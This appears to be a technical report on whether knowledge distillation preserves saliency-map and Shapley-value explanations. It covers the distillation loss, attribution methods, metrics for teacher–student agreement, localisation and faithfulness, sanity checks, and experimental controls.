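# Whether knowledge distillation preserves saliency and Shapley explanations of neural networks

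## Knowledge distillation, saliency maps and Shapley values

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an already trained larger network, the teacher. The student is faster and needs less memory, so it can run on small devices such as phones, and it often keeps most of the teacher's accuracy. Attribution methods explain a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Drawn over an image, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map.

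A teacher and its student might both correctly label a photograph "husky", even though the teacher's heatmap highlights the dog's face and the student's highlights the snow behind it. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, compared attribution maps for a teacher and a conventionally distilled student on the same image and found that they did not match. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, describe a well-known classifier that recognised huskies by their snowy setting.

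The mismatch matters most to someone who audits the large network and deploys the small one. Heatmaps can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found from its heatmaps that it relied on faces and hairstyles, because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. If a hospital distilled the repaired network and installed the student, the audit would still hold only if the student relied on the same parts of the image as the teacher. A good score on the usual test images would not reveal a difference, because those images tend to share the quirks of the training set.

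### The distillation loss

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature T = 1, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 4. The ranking stays the same, but at T = 4 the two less likely classes have enough probability to influence training.

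The probabilities a teacher assigns to the incorrect classes are the reason for using a teacher. Hinton and his co-authors point out that a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that this mistake is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities contain this information, which the true label lacks, but at T = 1 the relevant ones may be as small as one in a million and have almost no effect on the loss. A higher temperature makes them large enough for the student to learn from.

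The usual training objective combines the teacher's probabilities with the true labels. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, write it as

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_s) + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_t/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z_s/T)\big)$$

Here y is the true label, p_s is the student's probabilities at ordinary temperature, z_t and z_s are the teacher's and student's logits, and σ is the softmax.

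CE is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training on labels. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the true class, so the loss is 0.14 when that probability is 0.87 and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Hinton and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities. The two differ by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which does not depend on the student, so they train the student in the same way.

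Alpha, the soft-label weight, sets the teacher's share of the loss. At alpha = 1 the student learns only from the teacher. At alpha = 0 the same small network trains only on the true labels, which makes it an undistilled student. When T = 1, the loss amounts to ordinary cross-entropy against a blend of the label and the teacher's probabilities, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes. With alpha = 0.5 and the probabilities from the example above, the student's training targets are 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01 when class one is correct. Hinton's group generally got its best results with a high alpha, which weights the labels considerably less than the teacher.

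The factor T² compensates for the shrinking of the teacher term's gradient as T rises. Dividing the logits by T scales this gradient by 1/T, and softening also brings the two distributions closer together, which at high temperatures scales it by about 1/T again. Without the correction, doubling an already high temperature would cut the gradient to roughly a quarter, so tuning T would also change the balance between teacher and labels. In the high-temperature limit, the teacher term becomes a squared difference between the two sets of zero-centred logits, which is why training that matches only outputs is called logit distillation. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

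Distillation works well when judged by accuracy. Hinton and his co-authors trained a small network on handwritten digits, and it made 146 test errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when they added the teacher's soft targets at T = 20. The teacher made 67. But the loss depends only on the student's output probabilities, not on which parts of the image produce them, so a student can lower it while relying on different parts of the image from the teacher. Researchers can add a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the student's attributions and the teacher's, which this report calls explanation matching.

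Distillation can also produce a simple surrogate whose readable structure explains a large model. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) uses distillation for a related purpose, to make simple models more accurate.

### Saliency maps

The oldest relevant method, introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), produces a saliency map by computing the gradient of one class's score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The gradient can miss an important input where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at x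 = 2 is zero, so the method attributes none of the change to x.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed as a remedy, add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. A drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline.

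Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network processes an image into stacks of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For a class c with score y^c before the softmax, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of that score over each feature map A^k of the last convolutional layer to obtain a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$M^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g_k\,A^k\Big),\qquad g_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_u}$$

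Here g_k is the weight of feature map k, and u runs over the map's n cells. The ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, it has 14 by 14 cells, and software then stretches it to the size of the picture.

Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the Grad-CAM map by enlarging it and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Guided backpropagation shows fine detail such as stripes and whiskers, but its maps look nearly the same for every class. The combined map has this detail and Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the class.

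Grad-CAM gives a coarse map, while plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM give pixel-level maps. A student can match its teacher on a broad region, such as the left half of a dog, but differ on almost every pixel, so a result from one kind of map may not hold for the other. The methods also disagree on a single network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Comparing a teacher with a student therefore requires using the same method, with the same settings, on both.

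### Shapley values and the removal of features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning the members are input features and the winnings are the model's output. Let N be the set of all n features and v(S) the output when the model has only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

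The term in brackets is the change in output when feature i is added to a group S that lacks it. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding i, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

Suppose a model with two features, A and B, outputs 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. On its own, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

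*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the attributions sum to the model's output, absent features get nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows does not lose credit. The values must be estimated because the exact sum runs over every subset of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Kernel SHAP evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network layer by layer. With images, researchers often group pixels into patches, so a SHAP map can be coarse or pixel-level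 depending on what they treat as a feature. Alharbi and colleagues summed SHAP values within 19 patches per image because the pixel-level values were too sparse to use.

All of this takes v(S) for granted, and v(S) is where the trouble starts. A trained network expects a complete input. Nobody can simply leave out a patient's age or the upper half of a photograph, so "removing" a feature needs a rule for what goes in its place, and there are two main candidates:

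$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional rule keeps the values of the features in S and fills in the rest from background data, regardless of the kept values. The conditional rule averages only over data consistent with the kept values. For example, to remove income from a model's inputs for a 19-year-old when the model uses age and income, the interventional rule draws incomes from the whole population, while the conditional rule draws them from other 19-year-olds. The two rules give the same result when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

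*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the interventional and conditional rules produce different Shapley values. The model has two binary inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the second has no effect on the output. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1), the interventional rule assigns 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the conditional rule assigns 1/4 to each because x₂ determines x₁ in the data.

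The example extends to distillation. Suppose the teacher returns x₁ and the student returns x₂. Their outputs are identical on every input that ever occurs. The interventional rule assigns (1/2, 0) to the teacher and (0, 1/2) to the student, so their explanations disagree completely, while the conditional rule assigns (1/4, 1/4) to both. A study that reports "SHAP values" without stating which rule it used therefore omits a detail that could reverse its conclusion.

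Both rules have drawbacks. The conditional rule credits features that the model does not use, while the interventional rule, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, produces combinations of features that could never occur. This is a particular problem for a student, because distillation trains it to match the teacher on real data and leaves its behaviour elsewhere unconstrained. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice of rule should depend on the purpose. In its loan example, changing the features that the interventional rule ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster than changing those that the conditional rule ranked highest. In a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, the conditional rule found more of the true genes. By that reasoning, the interventional rule suits an audit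 of a student, because the aim is to explain the network itself.

The interventional rule is also more common in practice. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but approximated it by assuming independent features, which amounts to the interventional rule. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes this version as the most common, and according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for models built from decision trees.

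### Three meanings of "preserve"

Researchers who claim that distillation preserves explanations, or fails to, may be talking about any of three things.

Explanation agreement is the similarity between the student's attribution and the teacher's for the same input and class. An auditor who has examined only the teacher relies on this agreement when judging the student. Alharbi and his co-authors call it "faithfulness" to the teacher, an unfortunate term because most of the literature uses it to mean something else.

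Localisation accuracy is the share of an attribution that falls on the object or lesion people have marked. It is calculated without the teacher's map. Czufarow and Babin use it as their measure of interpretability, scoring heatmaps against hand-drawn object outlines.

Faithfulness usually refers to how well an explanation fits a single network. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as a visualisation's ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. Researchers test it by altering the input, for instance by covering a patch of the image, and checking whether the output changes as expected from the map.

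The husky example shows how easily agreement, faithfulness and localisation can diverge. Suppose the teacher relies on snow and the student has learned to do the same. Their maps agree, and both may be faithful, but localisation is poor because the attribution falls on the background. If the student has instead learned to recognise the dog, localisation improves but agreement falls sharply. Most people would prefer this student, even though distillation has failed as measured by agreement. The worst case is a map that scores well on localisation because it covers the dog, while the network relies on the snow. Rizzo and colleagues warn that such plausible but unfaithful explanations can deceive users about how a model works.

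Poor localisation does not prove that a saliency map is wrong, either. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlight the leaf. The network may well use the leaf as evidence for the butterfly, in which case an accurate map has to highlight pixels outside the butterfly.

Whichever meaning a study adopts, isolating the effect of distillation requires comparing the teacher with both the distilled student and the same small network trained without the teacher. A small network might rely on different pixels simply because it is small. If the undistilled student's maps differ from the teacher's just as much as the distilled student's do, the difference is due to size, and distillation has neither reduced nor increased it.

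## How preservation of explanations is measured

The three meanings of "preserve" need different measurements, which can be compared using an image divided into four cells. In this example, a dog's head is in cell 1, its body is in cell 2, and the other two cells are background. The teacher's attribution map is t = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and the student's is s = (0.3, 0.6, 0, 0.1). If both maps are accurate, the teacher relies mostly on the head and the student mostly on the body.

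### Agreement with the teacher

Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of n scores and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(t,s)=\frac{\sum_i t_i s_i}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

Here ‖t‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. The result is 1 when one map is a scaled copy of the other. For the four cells it is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, only slightly higher than the 0.74 between the teacher's map and a uniform map with 0.25 in every cell. Because Grad-CAM scores are never negative, even an uninformative map can have a high cosine similarity, so the measure is of little use without a baseline.

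Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, point out that there is no commonly agreed way to measure how far one attribution map deviates from another. They report the cosine together with a normalised L2 distance, on the grounds that the cosine misses differences in intensity. In its usual form, this distance divides each map by its own length before comparing them:

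$$d(t,s)=\left\lVert \frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert}-\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}\right\rVert, \qquad d^2 = 2-2\cos(t,s)$$

The second equation shows that the distance adds no information to the cosine for a single image, because dividing by length removes the overall intensity. The four-cell maps have a distance of 0.66, which follows directly from their cosine. The figures Park and colleagues report for distilled students fit this. In 11 of 12 cases, the distance is within about half a point of 100 × (1 − cosine), so the two columns of results provide nearly the same evidence. For example, a cosine of 0.705 comes with a distance of 29.84.

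Mean squared error does respond to intensity:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(t,s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (t_i-s_i)^2$$

The mean squared error for the four cells is 0.05. If the student's map were exactly half the teacher's in every cell, the cosine would be 1 and the mean squared error would be about 0.03. This sensitivity to scale is mostly a nuisance for heatmaps, since software usually rescales them before display. It can be useful for Shapley values, because they add up to a change in the output, and halving them all means that the change has halved.

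Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. When there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where r_i is the difference between cell i's rank in the two maps. Each of the four cells moves by one place, which gives 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

People looking at a heatmap mostly notice the brightest areas, so many comparisons use only the k highest-scoring features. The overlap is the share of the teacher's top k that also appears in the student's top k. In the example it is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, so the conclusion can depend on the choice of k. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version, which gives every feature outside the top k the same average rank, adds up the differences in rank, divides by the largest possible total, and subtracts the result from 1.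 For the four cells, this gives 0 for k = 1 and 0.75 for k = 2, where the swapped order of head and body lowers the score.

For methods that produce negative scores, it is useful to also measure the sign match, which is the share of the top k that appears in both maps with the same sign. Without it, a patch of snow could be counted as agreement even if it counts towards "husky" in the teacher and against it in the student.

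### Localisation against a human mask

The pointing game, also called point accuracy, measures the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's outline. ROC-AUC uses the whole map. It is the probability that a randomly chosen object pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced the two measures that Czufarow and Babin later applied to distilled students. With G as the set of pixels inside the mask and R_i as the score of pixel i,

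$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|\mathrm{top}_{|G|}(R)\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies on the object. Relevance rank accuracy takes the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the object contains, and counts how many lie on the object. Neither requires the map to fill the object's outline, which would penalise a network that recognises a dog from its head.

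In the four-cell example, the teacher and student get the same result on all of these measures. Both pass the pointing game, place 0.9 of their mass on the dog, and have a ROC-AUC and a rank accuracy of 1. Yet they disagree about which cell matters most. A mask does not distinguish the dog's head from its body, so distillation can preserve localisation but not agreement, and a study that reports only localisation would miss the change.

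Localisation scores also depend on factors unrelated to distillation. A uniform map has a mass accuracy equal to the object's share of the image, so small objects produce low scores. Scores also depend on how negative values are handled. For example, if the object covers the first two cells of the map (0.6, 0.3, −0.4, 0), discarding the negative value gives a mass accuracy of 1. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, as Czufarow and Babin do, raises the neutral fourth cell to 0.4 and reduces mass accuracy to 0.81. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of converting colour-channel scores into one positive map and reported the best result for each attribution method.

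A more basic problem is that a network may use evidence outside the object's mask. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and others that detected a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. They also note that always pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game, since photographers tend to put the subject there.

Their own benchmark reduces both problems by using computer-generated scenes. Each image contains 3 to 10 randomly placed geometric objects on a plain grey surface, and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" determines which object matters. Because the surface contains no clue to the answer, a network that answers correctly almost certainly has to use the objects, which can't be assumed with photographs.

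### Faithfulness to the student

Faithfulness tests need neither a mask nor a teacher. A deletion curve starts with the full image and removes cells from the highest-scoring to the lowest, recording the probability of the class after each removal. The usual summary is the average height of the curve:

$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_c\big(x^{(-k)}\big)$$

Here x^(−k) is the image without its k highest-scoring cells, and f_c is the probability of class c. A low value is good because removing the most important cells should make the probability fall early. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring cells first, so a high value is good.

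Suppose the student gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and removing cells 1 to 4 lowers it by 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0.1, regardless of the order. If cells are removed in the order of the student's own map, the probability falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.20. In the order of the teacher's map, it falls to 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.30. The teacher's map ranks the cells' importance to the student less accurately than the student's own map does, although both score 0.9 for mass accuracy. Anyone who plans to rely on an audit of the teacher could run this test by deleting pixels from the student's input in the order of the teacher's map.

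The faithfulness estimate replaces the curve with a correlation between each cell's score and the drop in output when that cell is missing:

$$\mathrm{FE}=\mathrm{corr}_i\big(R_i,\; f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

With the same numbers, it is 0.99 for the student's map and 0.41 for the teacher's map applied to the student. Monotonicity requires only that higher-scoring cells have larger effects, and researchers often measure it with a rank correlation. Definitions vary between papers. *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) describes both scores as correlations between the drop in accuracy and the proportion of deleted pixels.

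All of these tests use images unlike any in the network's training data. Blacking out part of a photograph may disrupt a classifier's prediction even if that part was unimportant. Wilfling and colleagues therefore blacked out random rectangles while training their students, so that the test images would be more like the training images. Their teacher was a ready-made network trained without this step, so a gap in deletion scores between teacher and student might partly reflect how well each handles black patches. Another remedy is to replace a region with a blurred copy of itself, which stays closer to a natural image.

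ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images. Researchers replace the top-scoring pixels in every image with an average colour, train a new network on the altered images, and compare its loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random pixels. However, the result describes the new network rather than the student. If a student relied on snow and its map correctly highlighted the snow, the new network could rely on the dog instead. Accuracy would then barely fall, and the student's accurate map would score poorly.

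Deletion scores also need a reference point. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), saliency maps from a network with completely random weights did slightly better on deletion than maps of pure noise, so part of a good score can come from the architecture and the image alone. Arras and colleagues recommend comparing scores with those from a random order of removal and from the most damaging order that a brute-force search can find.

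A faithfulness score also cannot replace a comparison of the maps themselves. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared four attribution methods on networks that make predictions from databases. When the task was to predict how many patients in a clinical trial would suffer severe adverse events, two methods had a ranking similarity of only 0.68 over the top 20% of columns, but their faithfulness scores were nearly the same. Different sets of columns can carry much the same information, as can different sets of pixels.

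### Controls for a sound comparison

Suppose the average cosine between teacher and student is 0.78. Whether distillation caused the disagreement depends on what else could produce it.

A student's explanations may differ from its teacher's because the student is smaller. Training the same small network without distillation makes it possible to measure the effect of size. Wilfling and colleagues included this control by training the network with soft-label weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0 means no distillation. They trained five networks at each weight because a single run can do well by chance.

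Explanations can also differ by chance. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two teachers with the same architecture and data still produce different explanations. Comparing two teachers trained from different random seeds shows how much disagreement to expect without compression. A student whose explanations agree with its teacher's at 0.78 is almost as close to the teacher as a second teacher would be if the two teachers agree at 0.80, but much less close if they agree at 0.97.

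The effect of the random seed depends on what a study measures. *CASE* (2025) retrained DenseNet-201, an image classifier, with five seeds and ranked attribution methods by how strongly their maps depend on the class. The ranking was the same for every seed. This suggests that comparisons between methods may not depend much on the seed, but the maps for individual images could still change, as can happen with the medical heatmaps discussed later.

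Both maps must also explain the same class. By default, most software explains the class that the network predicts. If the teacher predicts "husky" and the student predicts "wolf", the default maps explain different classes, and comparing them mixes a change in prediction with a change in explanation. Choosing the same class for both networks solves this only if the maps depend on the class. In an additional experiment in *CASE*, most methods produced maps that did not differ significantly between class labels, and the result depended heavily on the layer from which the researchers took the maps. The maps must therefore also come from comparable layers in the two networks.

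Finally, results for inputs that both networks classify correctly should be reported separately. Park and colleagues scored each network only on the inputs it classified correctly, reasoning that maps for misclassified images are likely to break down. This avoids penalizing a weak student unfairly, but the teacher and student are then scored on different images, and the student's are probably easier. Using only the inputs that both classify correctly removes that difference. The remaining inputs should still have their own figures, since an auditor would most want to know about them.

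### Maps that barely depend on the weights

Agreement between two maps is informative only if the maps reflect what the networks have learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps do this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the maps. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even after every layer had been randomized. The maps that hardly changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no information from any network.

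In a second test, the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

Czufarow and Babin's pixel-level scores come from Guided Grad-CAM. With this method, a teacher and student could appear to agree simply because both maps trace the edges in the same photograph, so the pixel-level findings need to be confirmed with another method.

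Measured agreement also depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. For integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high when they used absolute values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. A study of distillation that takes absolute values could therefore report strong agreement between maps whose signed values are uncorrelated.

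These failures occur partly because a network's architecture shapes its saliency map before any training. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) cites a result in which a simple classifier reached a 2% error rate on handwritten digits using features from an untrained three-layer convolutional network. A teacher and student from the same family of architectures will share some of this built-in structure, so the teacher's agreement with an untrained copy of the student is a useful additional baseline.

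Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the randomisation test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained and a random network can both reasonably highlight it, and the similarity between their saliency maps is weak evidence about the attribution method. Guided backpropagation passed the test on tasks they built so that only part of the image determined the label.

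Another objection, from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, is that the test rewards maps for changing, which noise does most reliably. They prove that, under mild conditions, uncorrelated random maps minimise the expected value of the similarity index used in the test. They also show that randomising the top layers preserves part of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, for example, no later layer can, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. In their own tests, which blurred parts of the image, guided backpropagation described the network better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did.

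*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is more critical of guided backpropagation. But it found that for every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified, including the Shapley value estimator DeepLift SHAP, the explanations change when the network's weights are randomised.

The test is better for identifying particular maps that may be unreliable than for ranking methods. In distillation, a method that mostly traces edges makes agreement between teacher and student look too high. A noisy method such as the plain gradient makes it look too low, because two networks that use the same evidence will still have different noise.

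### From attributions to interventions

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) measures how well attributions predict the effect of changing what they score. The experiment does not involve distillation. Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, many of which a person can interpret. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to classify film reviews as positive or not from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

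The next experiment increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. Over 116 features, the rank correlation between the sizes of the SHAP score and the effect was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. Squaring these figures suggests that the scores account for 7% or 8% of the variation in the ranking of effects. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157 that were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

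For the neural-network probe, agreement among SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Attributions can evidently resemble each other much more than they resemble the measured effects, which is a reason not to treat teacher–student agreement as evidence that either map is right.

In a further test, the two researchers edited the text itself so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. SHAP distinguished the affected features from others fairly well when they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence (ROC-AUC 0.792), but was close to guessing when they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence (0.520).

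These figures probably understate how well SHAP describes the network it is applied to. SHAP was applied to the probe, but the interventions tested GPT-2. A probe can use features that GPT-2 does not use for the same purpose. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one task. When the researchers repeated it with random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The low correlations are a reason to test attributions by intervention, but they do not give a general error rate for SHAP.

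### Making the shortcut and the object disagree

The most informative check is to construct inputs for which a shortcut and the true feature imply different answers. On ordinary photographs, a network that recognises huskies and one that recognises snow give the same predictions. Their predictions differ for a husky on grass or a wolf on snow, because only the first network relies on the animal. The same check works for the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal. Given (1, 0), a teacher that returns the first input outputs 1, and a student that returns the second outputs 0.

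Yona and Greenfeld's experiment with pairs of photographs is a good model for the design. They placed two images side by side in random order, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label always came from the first group. A network could score well only by learning to disregard the image from the second group, so they knew what a correct saliency map should look like. Before this training, the network's maps highlighted both the espresso and the baboon. Afterward, they highlighted only the espresso.

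To apply the idea to distillation, researchers would train the teacher on images in which a shortcut usually accompanies the object, distil the student on the same images, and then test both on images that break the link. For each animal they can compute the effect of swapping only the background:

$$\Delta_{\text{background}} = f_c(\text{husky, snow}) - f_c(\text{husky, grass})$$

If this value is 0.05 for the teacher and 0.60 for the student, it shows without any heatmap that the student has learned to depend on snow and the teacher has not. This known difference can then be used to test the heatmaps. The student's map should place much more weight on the background than the teacher's, and if the two maps look alike, the attribution method has failed to detect the difference. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, supports this kind of test, and explanation-matching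 studies have used it.

The design detects only shortcuts that researchers think to test. If they vary only the snow, they will not discover that a student has started to rely on a camera watermark. Pasted images can also look artificial, so the swap should include a control in which the husky moves from one snowy scene to another. If that alone changes the student's output, the network is reacting to the editing.

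## The case that explanations carry over to the student

The case for transfer starts with the teacher's probabilities, which show which classes are similar. Given a photograph of a Border Collie or a German Shepherd, a good teacher assigns more probability to other dog breeds than to "valley". Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* that a student has to learn the features dogs share, such as ears, torsos and tails, to reproduce both distributions. Matching the true labels doesn't require this. If the teacher and the student both rely on these shared features, their heatmaps should both fall on the animal.

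The review *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020) describes it as commonly acknowledged that the student learns about similarity between classes from soft labels. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported that distilled networks learn more visual concepts than networks trained on raw data.

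A rival account is that distillation helps partly through regularisation, because soft labels of any kind discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing does this without a teacher, by blending the true label with a uniform distribution so that every wrong class gets the same small probability. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as behaving partly like an adaptive form of label smoothing, while *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) presents evidence against that reading. A uniform distribution contains no information about the teacher, so if distillation worked only through regularisation, there would be little reason to expect the student's heatmaps to move towards the teacher's.

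### Heatmaps closer to the teacher's

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether explanations carry over to the student. The experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and two pairs of convolutional networks: a ResNet-50 teacher with a ResNet-18 student, and a VGG-19 teacher with a VGG-11 student. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

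They compared three ways of distilling, each added to the ordinary loss on the labels. The first was logit distillation at T = 4. The second, "hint" training, makes the student's features at a middle layer match the teacher's, after a learned mapping that adjusts for their different sizes. The third, contrastive distillation, moves the student's features just before the output towards the teacher's features for the same image and away from the teacher's features for images of other classes.

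For each of 5,000 random test images, the team computed Grad-CAM maps of the true class for the teacher, the distilled student and an undistilled student. They then counted how often the distilled student's map was the closer of the two to the teacher's:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(t_j,d_j)>\cos(t_j,u_j)\big]$$

Here t, d and u are the maps of the teacher, the distilled student and the undistilled student for image j, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds. Comparing two undistilled students trained from different seeds should give about 50%, and it did. Logit and contrastive distillation scored significantly above that in both pairs of networks. Hint training also scored above it, but by a smaller margin. Ojha and colleagues plot the percentages.

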